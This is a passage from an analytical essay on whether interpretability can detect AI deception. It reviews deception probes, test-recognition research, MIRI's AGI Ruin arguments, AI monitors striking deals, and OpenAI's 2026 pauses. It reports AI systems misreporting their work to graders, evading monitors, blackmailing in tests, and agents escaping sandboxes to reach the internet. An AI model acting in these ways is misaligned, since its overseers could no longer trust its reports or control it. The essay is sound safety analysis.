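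The two also disagreed about whether honesty is unusually hard to teach. The pessimist thought it was, because "avoid deception" rules out a large and irregular range of behaviour, while an engineering goal specifies one result. A third reader answered that language models learned to write poetry even though nobody can define it precisely. The pessimist replied that a slightly wrong idea of poetry does no harm, but a capable system with a slightly wrong idea of deception might do a great deal. The pessimist's point seems stronger, since Soares's argument is about cases near the edge of the concept of deception.

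### Evasion with no thinking at all

An experiment with simulated organisms shows that evading an overseer doesn't require any thoughts. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying how such organisms evolve and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to speed up at random, so some of them passed the test.

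Jose's *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* uses this case to explain Soares's argument. Mutation and selection alone produced the organisms' deception, so there was no mind in which to look for a plan. Jose expects that an AI could similarly arrive at deception by trying different approaches and keeping what succeeds, especially if people use it for a long time.

Ofria finally solved his problem by tracking replication speed along each lineage and, as the simulation ran, deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. As a reader of Jose's post noted, the organisms then had nothing to gain by behaving well in a test, because there was no laxer environment to return to afterward. In Soares's terms, Ofria had made it false that deception is useful. Jose doubts that developers could do the same with an advanced AI, because they may notice a danger too late to stop it and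 can't judge all the long-term effects of what the AI does.

Jose would instead give the AI goals that include not deceiving people. A model that deceives people in this roundabout way can work out that they end up deceived, but it has no reason to think about it. Jose proposes to give it a reason through "high-level interpretability". Researchers would learn what goals generally look like inside such systems, read a particular system's goal, and train the system according to how much people like that goal. This would be training on an interpretability reading, which carries the danger described in point 27. Jose argues that people can compare goals more safely than plans, because a bad plan can look good, but the goal that looks best is the best if the tool reads the true goal robustly. Nobody has a tool that does this, and Jose expects it to be difficult to build.

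### Testing the premises

Most of the five premises are empirical. The first depends on the system's goals and how people oversee it. It was true by design in FAR.AI's experiments, where undetected lies scored higher than the truth. The second is nearly part of what people mean by general intelligence, though how consistently real systems pursue goals is an open question. Researchers could test the fifth by suppressing increasingly abstract forms of deceptive reasoning and measuring what other abilities a model loses.

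The fourth premise is the most important and the hardest to test. Researchers could train a model to avoid deception in ordinary conversation, then give it tasks where the same deceptive option appears in an unfamiliar, more abstract form. If the aversion carried over, and more reliably in more capable models, the premise would look weaker. Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens give mixed hints. Some concepts carried over from English to Chinese, but the model kept writing Spanish after researchers swapped the language in its activations, so the same information can exist in a form that an intervention doesn't change.

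The premise would be more plausible if deception had no common pattern inside a model. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that "the model is deceiving the user" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, while interpretability describes its calculations, and these descriptions may not match neatly. A chess program that searches through possible moves can prefer one move to another without any single number inside it representing that preference. A commenter replied that some such states do have a simple counterpart, such as the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse requests. Smith agreed that deception might have one too, but objected to plans that assume it does.

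Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, provide some evidence. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, by giving it the same factual sentences under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive. The generic version of this method, from Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, had caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses in its original tests, though its developers did not consider it a robust defence. Natarajan and colleagues compared it with probes for 16 particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. They measured success as

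AUC = P(score of a deceptive response > score of an honest one)

for responses chosen at random, so a probe that only guesses gets 0.5.

On one set of questions about known facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697. Over ten datasets, the best specialised probe beat the generic one by 0.108 on average. That average is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own results. They conclude that developers should build detectors for the particular kinds of deception that worry them instead of looking for a universal one.

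This supports Soares's view that deceptiveness isn't one simple property of thoughts. But Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on examples from each dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The probes may have partly learned quirks of the datasets, but the model's activations evidently differed between responses labelled honest and those labelled deceptive. The fourth premise, however, requires a system to deceive people in a way that resembles nothing in the detector's training, whereas each of these probes was trained on examples of what it had to find.

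### The shortage of labelled cases

Testing a deception detector requires examples of a model being deceptive and examples of it being honest, with labels researchers can trust. In November 2025, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a case, researchers therefore have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

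It is often unclear whether a model has a plan. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been deliberately concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, in which case the model fooled its overseer without a deceptive thought. But training had rewarded that habit directly, whereas Soares expects a system to arrive at deception by combining habits it learned for other purposes.

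Role-play also makes deception hard to label, because a model that knows it is writing fiction for a researcher may not be trying to fool anyone. In one example from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, which MASK would count as dishonest. It also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a thriller. When the researchers asked it what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it very often answered "AI safety researcher".

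A prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen through most further questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Researchers who label the claim to be Qwen as a lie might therefore be training a lie detector on sincere statements.

The researchers considered several ways around these problems and found none sufficient. They could take labels from the chain of thought whenever a model writes down its intention to deceive. But a detector that did well on these labels might recognize only deception that a model puts into words, and interpretability matters most for deception that it doesn't. They could train a model to hold a false belief and then lie about it, but they would still have to check that the model really held the belief. Agents that use software and take actions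 might provide better evidence, because an action can contradict what a model says, but researchers would have even more possible explanations to rule out.

This supports Soares in one respect, since developers can't currently show that a detector works on the kind of deception that worries them most. A clean result from one is therefore weak evidence of safety. But the DeepMind researchers think a detector trained on simple cases might well work on strategic deception. They regard the difficulties as surmountable and expect better test cases to come from studying how agents cheat in complex tasks.

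Better labels might still not settle Soares's argument. Smith and colleagues want examples in which a model acts because of how the action will affect someone's beliefs. They leave reflexive deception to ordinary behavioural tests, reasoning that a model without a plan won't try to defeat those tests. The AI in Soares's story fits neither group, because it has no recognizable intention to mislead anyone but still gets around the people checking its work. Even a perfect score on a well-labelled collection of strategic lies might not show how well a detector would do on a system like that.

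## Whether the tools would hold for a superintelligence

Researchers can test interpretability tools only on the models they have, and none of those is a superintelligence. In point 26 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that finding a plot in a medium-strength system does not let anyone build a high-strength system without one. Part of the difficulty is that the second system is stronger. Suppose developers found the plot, retrained the system and then found no plot when they scanned it again. To conclude anything about a much stronger successor, they would need a reason to think that both the retraining and the scan would still work on it.

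### What changes as systems get stronger

Points 10 to 15 explain why Yudkowsky doubts this. He is mostly discussing training methods, but his reasons also apply to tools.

In point 10, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and marking the results as bad. They have to train it while its mistakes are harmless and hope that what it learned carries over. Detectors have the same limitation, because researchers have to set the alarm threshold and measure the error rate on examples from systems too weak to kill their operators. In point 11, he argues that tasks such as building nanotechnology are too expensive for a system to fail at a million times in training. Researchers would therefore also have few recordings of a system doing the real task on which to check a tool.

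Point 12 treats greater intelligence as a distribution shift in itself. A smarter system has options that a weaker one lacked, and probably new ways of thinking. A problem may therefore first appear in the smarter system, or return there after a patch seemed to remove it from the weaker one. A probe that separated honest from dishonest answers in the weaker system may miss the same dishonesty in the smarter one if that system represents it differently. FAR.AI's lie detectors made many more mistakes even when researchers just applied them to a different dataset.

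In point 13, Yudkowsky expects that a system will deliberately look more aligned to deceive its programmers. If people know nothing else about when alignment problems appear, he guesses that this one comes about halfway through the order, so around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after it. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without macros, but the model used one and added a line to its script claiming it hadn't. A reading of its activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader. By Yudkowsky's estimate, then, around half of the problems have yet to appear, and no tool has been tested on them. But one problem placed at random could come anywhere in the order, so the remaining share might as easily be 5 percent or 95 percent.

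Developers can also deliberately cause problems before they would arise on their own, as researchers do when they plant hidden aims in models. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps if developers foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that also work on the real ones. An auditing tool that finds planted faults has been tested only on faults that somebody thought of.

Point 14 describes a system that considers killing and replacing its programmers as a real option only when it expects to succeed, and by then it is too late for a trial run. Researchers can stage the situation for a weaker model, but the model may take it for fiction, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. The most important detector, the one for a system seriously considering this option, may therefore have no genuine examples to train on.

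In point 15, Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. He again cites human evolution, in which contraception and much other technology arrived very quickly by evolutionary standards. A developer who relied on a probe, a chain-of-thought monitor and behavioural tests could lose all three in one upgrade. This risk depends largely on speed, because if each system were only slightly stronger than the last, developers could check and recalibrate their tools at every step.

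### Tools that already fail on a different model

Recalibration is sometimes necessary even between small models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models to find the layer where a probe best detects whether a model recognizes a test. In two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, that layer was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. Someone who validated a probe on a small model in these families and used it at the same depth in a large one would miss the layer where it works best.

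Such changes may also be hard to forecast. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that test recognition grows with model size, following a power law, in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. But when Manek sampled more sizes within each family, the trend was uneven and sometimes reversed. Researchers can find the new best layer if they have labelled examples from the larger model. They can write these examples themselves for test recognition, but not for a real plan to kill people.

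Training can also defeat a tool when the model's size stays the same. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in different ways. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and were then trained to imitate answers that didn't reveal it. Audits of these models succeeded 51.3 percent of the time, averaged across tools. Other models learned from example conversations, and their training also penalised confessions. Success on these fell to 22.2 percent. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers warn that a benchmark with only one kind of target can create false confidence. The experiment shows that a good result on one kind of model may mean little for another, though it doesn't measure the effect of intelligence, because the harder-to-audit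 models were no smarter than the others.

### AIs that read other AIs

People in the AI industry have told Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI has too many thoughts for humans to monitor, other AIs can monitor them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two reply that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem". They argue that a weak AI will probably have trouble reading thoughts that brilliant human scientists can't, while an AI smart enough to read them is likely to be dangerous itself and unlikely to do exactly what people ask.

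Using one untrustworthy AI to check another might not help either. In point 35 of MIRI's list, an AI that designs nanotechnology offers half the universe to any AI checker that approves its design. The checker accepts because it can verify that the designer will keep its promise. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't make this kind of deal, so the scenario is a reason to distrust superintelligent monitors but not current ones.

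One answer to the dilemma is to make the reader out of the model itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a Claude model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from the original model and describes it in words. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description z and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic trained them together to minimise the average error

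L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. To report how well this works, the researchers used

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average, and 1 if it is always exactly right. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up on summaries of text, and training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This responds to both halves of the dilemma. The verbalizer starts out with the same abilities as the model it reads, so it isn't obviously too weak. Training also rewards it for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, not for reassuring ones. If the activation contains a plan, omitting it should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may therefore report honestly even when the original model would lie.

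But the two copies could develop a private code that people misread. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seemed to carry most of the information. They still think enough training would probably produce such a code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became garbled while the score rose. Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

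The verbalizer also often invents details that aren't in the text the model was processing, and this didn't improve with training. Anthropic's researchers therefore trust recurring themes more than single claims, and check them by other means. In one test they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used it, and circuit tracing supported this.

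Anthropic also gave the method to an AI auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. These all came from one hidden motive, which was to do what the model believed the AI graders used in training would like. An Anthropic auditing agent had found this motive in 2025 with the help of sparse autoencoders, but only when the autoencoders' training data included the documents that had planted it. In the new test, the auditor had no access to those documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary, reports that the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new method and in less than 3 percent without it.

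The improvement was large, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Its job was also easier than monitoring a superintelligence would be, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was newer and more capable than its target. AuditBench suggests the auditor is often the weak point. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, which was a good clue because the target model faked solutions to coding tests, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of their tools.

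The dilemma may also leave out AIs that are good enough to advance interpretability but still weak enough for people to control. Neel Nanda has said that huge numbers of such AIs might well work on the problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that he can't predict what they would discover. Yudkowsky and Soares don't prove that no such AIs could exist. But people would have to trust the AIs' research, which they might not be able to check.

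### Models that recognize a test

Behavioural tests become less reliable as models get better at noticing that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain that a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A test fails this condition if the model recognizes it and acts differently as a result. The test can still be informative if the task itself makes the model suspicious and people set the same tasks in real use, because the model will be equally suspicious there.

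*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The developers of a model called Beam count such remarks as a check on their safety tests, but concede in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the absence of remarks isn't evidence that the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

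Heidari and colleagues looked for the suspicion of being tested inside six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, in which the prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, and subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other. At the best layer, the resulting direction distinguished standard honesty-test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign that it recognized a test. On individual prompts, the internal score hardly predicted whether the answer would show such a sign, and for most models it did no better than a random direction. Pushing activations towards the "test" side did make three of the four models they tried mention tests more.

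An AUC just above 0.7 is modest, especially at a layer chosen because it did best. Real conversations also differ from test questions in topic and style. Anthropic got more detailed evidence from its verbalizer, finding signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, though the model never mentioned suspecting a test.

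Nobody can check these readings against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from test recognition, the readings rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, the readings fell or stayed the same. The researchers don't treat the percentages as calibrated. In the blackmail test, the verbalizer found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because they had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

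This is some of the best evidence that interpretability can improve other safety checks. Interpretability can show when a test is unreliable because the model suspects it is being tested, and researchers can then suppress that suspicion and test again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But this might not work on the system in point 14. An AI that is waiting until it is sure to win has no reason to behave worse in real use than in a test, so removing its suspicion would reveal nothing unless the test also convinced it that its opportunity had come.

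### Nanda's case for several layers

In 2025 Nanda wrote that no current line of research, in interpretability or anything else, is likely to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligence. He once thought interpretability could. He suggested a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough threshold for high reliability. He thinks people rightly distrust behavioural tests but don't hold interpretability to the same standard, even though it can't easily rule out deception either.

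Nanda still wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several, and thinks it would be worth funding even if it helped only with powerful AIs that fall short of superintelligence. A layer can be valuable without being very accurate if it catches some of what the others miss.

Suppose each of three layers misses 10 percent of dangerous plans. If their failures are independent, the chance that a plan gets past all three is

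0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent, which would just meet Nanda's standard. If they all fail on the same plans, the figure is 10 percent, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a little overlap does a lot of damage. If 1 percent of dangerous plans defeat every layer and the other failures are independent, about 1.1 percent get through, more than ten times as many as with full independence.

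The arrangement of the layers also matters. Nanda suggests using cheap probes first and running a more expensive check only when a probe raises an alarm. This saves money and filters out false alarms, but the expensive check is never run on plans the probes miss. If two stages each miss 10 percent independently, 19 percent of dangerous plans get through. To reach 0.1 percent, all three layers have to check every plan.

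Two of Yudkowsky's points give reasons to expect the layers to fail together. Point 15 says that one jump in capability could undermine several layers at once, and point 28 says that a powerful AI searches options that people never consider. Even if the layers fail independently on ordinary plans, that is little protection against an AI that looks for the plans that get past all of them. If one harmful plan in 1,000 would get past every layer, an AI that examined 1,000 plans at random and could tell which ones would get through would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

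The layers examine different things, so we can expect them to fail separately. An AI that avoids writing down a plan may still have to represent it in its activations, where a probe might detect it. Searching for a safe way past the defences may itself set off an alarm. The AI would also need to know what each layer misses, and developers don't have to tell it.

AuditBench supports both sides. Giving the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, lowered its overall success rate from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. With Petri, it recognized models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its success on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. A developer who ran both audits would therefore catch more than with either alone. Yet nearly every tool failed to help on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, which were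 also the best at hiding. The same AI auditor operated all the tools, which may explain some of the overlap in their failures.

### Whether fine detail can predict behaviour

Some critics doubt that even an excellent reading of a network would reveal what an advanced AI will do. They argue that such an AI may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shorter way to find out what it will do than to run it. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without simulating every moment in between. Ecologists usually can't predict an invasive species' effect on a habitat with a similar shortcut, because the effect depends on many interacting parts and on opportunities the species itself creates. The critics think an advanced AI in the real world would be more like the species. The best way to predict its behaviour would be to run it in the exact environment where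 people intend to use it, which point 10 rules out for a lethal system.

The critics cite the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, which they regard as a failure. AI researchers have much better access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain, but the critics reply that better access doesn't create a shortcut if none exists.

The argument rests on an analogy with biology, and nobody has shown that neural networks are irreducible in the sense the argument requires. It also doesn't rule out coarse predictions, which the critics accept are sometimes possible for AI. Physicists, for example, can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Someone might similarly be able to tell whether an AI is planning to kill people without knowing each step of the plan.

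Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five such conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of that language in the verbalizer's descriptions well before the model began to write in it. They chose these conversations because the model had switched languages, so they didn't show that such signs reliably predict a switch. But the descriptions did contain some information about what the model would do, without anyone having to predict its exact words.

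Even if people could read an AI's aims accurately, they would still be uncertain about the effects of its actions. In point 29, Yudkowsky argues that people can't judge those effects by inspecting the AI's outputs, because the effects depend on a world that people only partly understand.

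## Whether a warning would make developers stop

Amodei's proposal allows a developer who finds a dangerous plan inside a model to refuse to run the model, rather than repair it or retrain it until the warning disappears. This is the least demanding use of interpretability, since it requires only a warning that people trust and are willing to act on, and it avoids many of the technical objections. MIRI's doubts are mostly about how people would respond. Developers may not recognize the warning or may have no plan for what to do next, and their competitors may ignore it.

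### One developer refuses and another goes ahead

In point 26 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that people do know what is going on inside an AI while it is still too weak to kill them. He writes that this would "just result in us dying with more dignity" if DeepMind refused to run the system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroyed the world two years later. In this example, the reading is accurate and DeepMind acts on it, but that does not prevent another developer from causing the catastrophe.

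The reasons, given in point 4, are that the chips used for AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide.

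Yudkowsky had described the sequence in more detail in 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow about a year later. If that group was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. But within another two years the technology would reach Facebook, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. Even if the first three groups kept their systems below lethal levels, he said, "the 4th party will go for it".

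A simple calculation shows why the number of developers matters. If n developers decide independently, and each heeds the warning with probability p, the chance that they all do is

pⁿ

If ten developers decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten would stop is about 35 percent. To get that above 90 percent, each developer would have to be about 99 percent likely to stop. Real developers wouldn't decide independently, though. The same evidence might persuade all of them, or they might all dismiss it for the same reason.

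One participant in the chat objected that Yudkowsky was describing a failure of coordination, not a technical problem. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, but he didn't think Earth would ever do that. He said people would still have to solve the technical problem with any plausible amount of coordination. Another participant asked whether public fear could slow everyone down. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. He also worried that officials would use the fear to argue for building the technology first.

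The participant pointed out that lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that public fear of the technology had also blocked its good uses and driven the science into other countries.

His preface to the transcript is less bleak. He acknowledges that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, and says that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He also thinks it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately, because something unexpected might turn up. So even in his view, a warning that causes a delay has some value, and much more if people can use the delay to make progress on alignment.

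In an online comment about testing models for dangerous capabilities, Soares wrote that he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding if the tests found them. He predicted that developers would either train against their transparency tools, continue to disaster in some other way, or realize that they were in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. If they slowed down, they would need another route, such as simulating human brains or a very different way of training AI.

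Soares therefore doesn't rule out that a warning could make people stop, but he objects that nobody has prepared for it. He would rather people set hard limits on capabilities now and work on alternative methods, and he thinks tests could help by measuring whether developers stay within the limits.

### The strain gauges on the Titan

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a historical example of an alarm that failed. By their account, the tourism company OceanGate took paying customers two and a half miles down to the wreck of the Titanic in a five-person submersible, Titan. When critics said Titan's carbon-fibre hull would fail, the company answered that acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give warning.

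In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull. He said monitoring wasn't enough, because a catastrophic failure could happen in milliseconds. He refused to authorize tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him.

On 15 July 2022, passengers on Titan heard a loud bang on the way up, and the instruments showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognized this as an emergency. Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard, including the company's co-founder, Stockton Rush.

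Yudkowsky and Soares think OceanGate might have heeded the readings if it had been able to identify the dangerous ones using a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. They argue that AI developers also lack a comparable theory of AI. Nobody knows how an AI's thoughts will change as it gets smarter, so nobody knows which of today's readings are important. For example, researchers can sometimes get current AIs to try to kill their operators in laboratory tests, but can't tell how much of this is strategy and how much is role-play. Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to dismiss such results as not real. They concede that the engineers may usually be right, but say this isn't good enough when a single failure is lethal.

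The comparison fits the present state of interpretability well. When Anthropic's Jacobian lens showed "threat" and "survival" alongside "fake" and "fictional", nobody could say for certain what the model intended. The comparison also fits because OceanGate used its sensors as a reason to keep diving. An alarm can make people less safe if it encourages them to take a risk and they then ignore it.

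But a strain gauge can only give a number, while an interpretability tool may eventually show what a plan contains. People would need much less theory to see the danger in a confirmed plan to kill the operators than in a change in hull strain. Researchers can also find out what a reading means by copying a model and running it thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, whereas OceanGate couldn't test thousands of hulls until they failed.

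Unlike an AI developer with competitors, OceanGate could have removed the danger to its passengers by not diving, since no rival would have taken them down in the same hull. The Titan is therefore a good example of people failing to act on a warning, but it doesn't support point 26, in which the first developer does act. The comparison also understates the danger of AI in one respect, because experts could study the wreckage of the Titan and work out what had gone wrong, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive the equivalent failure of a superintelligence.

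### What clear evidence could change

Point 26 assumes that DeepMind's discovery has no effect on Facebook. But if DeepMind published its evidence and outsiders could reproduce it, other developers would have a new reason to stop. A government could then restrain developers who remained unconvinced. Amodei had this political use of interpretability in mind when he wrote that compelling evidence might make a slowdown barely possible.

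Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, makes a related argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He rejects the idea that safety depends on a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a single drastic step, taken with the help of an aligned AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, partly by advancing alignment research and by "convincingly demonstrating the risk" of unaligned ones.

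Christiano also has more hope for ordinary politics. He agrees that government restrictions on access to powerful computers would be historically unusual, but he thinks they are much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival would suggest. He also calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about how much researchers could come to understand through interpretability and what they could do with it. Yudkowsky often objects to one particular use of the tools, such as training on them, and Christiano replies that future researchers can choose a use that works. One such use may be an alarm that developers keep out of training.

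Christiano is not confident that an alarm would work, though. He thinks catastrophically risky systems could exist before there is strong agreement about the danger. Even with agreement, he sees a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him more pessimistic. He also expects developers to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

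Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about how much partial measures are worth than about whether people can be relied on to stop. Christiano acknowledges that he presents his disagreements mostly without argument, so his reply shows that an informed critic judges the prospects differently, but doesn't establish that he is right.

Such evidence would also be valuable for MIRI's own policy. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, much like the worldwide stop that would be necessary according to point 4. Governments would have to agree to it before any disaster and against the wishes of a rich industry. Clear evidence of a dangerous plan inside an actual model might persuade officials who are unmoved by theoretical arguments. It would also make the calculation above less discouraging, because a few governments could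 decide for all ten developers.

To make developers stop, the evidence would have to be hard to dismiss as role-play, and there would have to be some reason to think it applied to other companies' models too. Otherwise each developer could say that only its competitor's model was dangerous. Officials might also react as Yudkowsky feared in 2021 and try to build a safer version before anyone else.

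### What made OpenAI pause in 2026

Until 2026, there was little evidence about whether a leading developer would interrupt its own work over a safety warning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company then restored this work piece by piece.

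A second warning came from tests of the still unreleased Astra. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability defined in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy had committed the company to pausing development at this level until it had worked out further safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

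OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. By then OpenAI had gathered more evidence of what Astra could do. In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

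The August pause therefore followed an incident and a test of capabilities, not a reading of what a model was trying to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but that isn't in his remark. OpenAI later called Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

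A second pause began in September, after a research model was found to have used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to find ways out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

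During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is closer to the alarm Amodei wants, since the tests concerned what the model was disposed to do and OpenAI acted before the release. But the alarm still came from the model's behaviour, and a company that shelves a release may keep using the model internally. OpenAI warns that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could also do harm during development.

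These events count against the claim in the book's supplement that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to warning signs. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the escape to the internet were failures that had already happened, whereas the Titan's strain readings came before it failed. An attack against another company is easier to act on than an ambiguous pattern in a model's activations.

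The pauses were also easy to end. The September pause ended when engineers had repaired software, closed network routes and improved their monitoring, all of which they knew how to do. If a scan showed that a model had the goal of getting rid of its operators, better sandboxes would not remove that goal, and it is much less clear what would justify resuming. Soares says nobody has a workable plan for that situation.

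### An alarm that starts with activations

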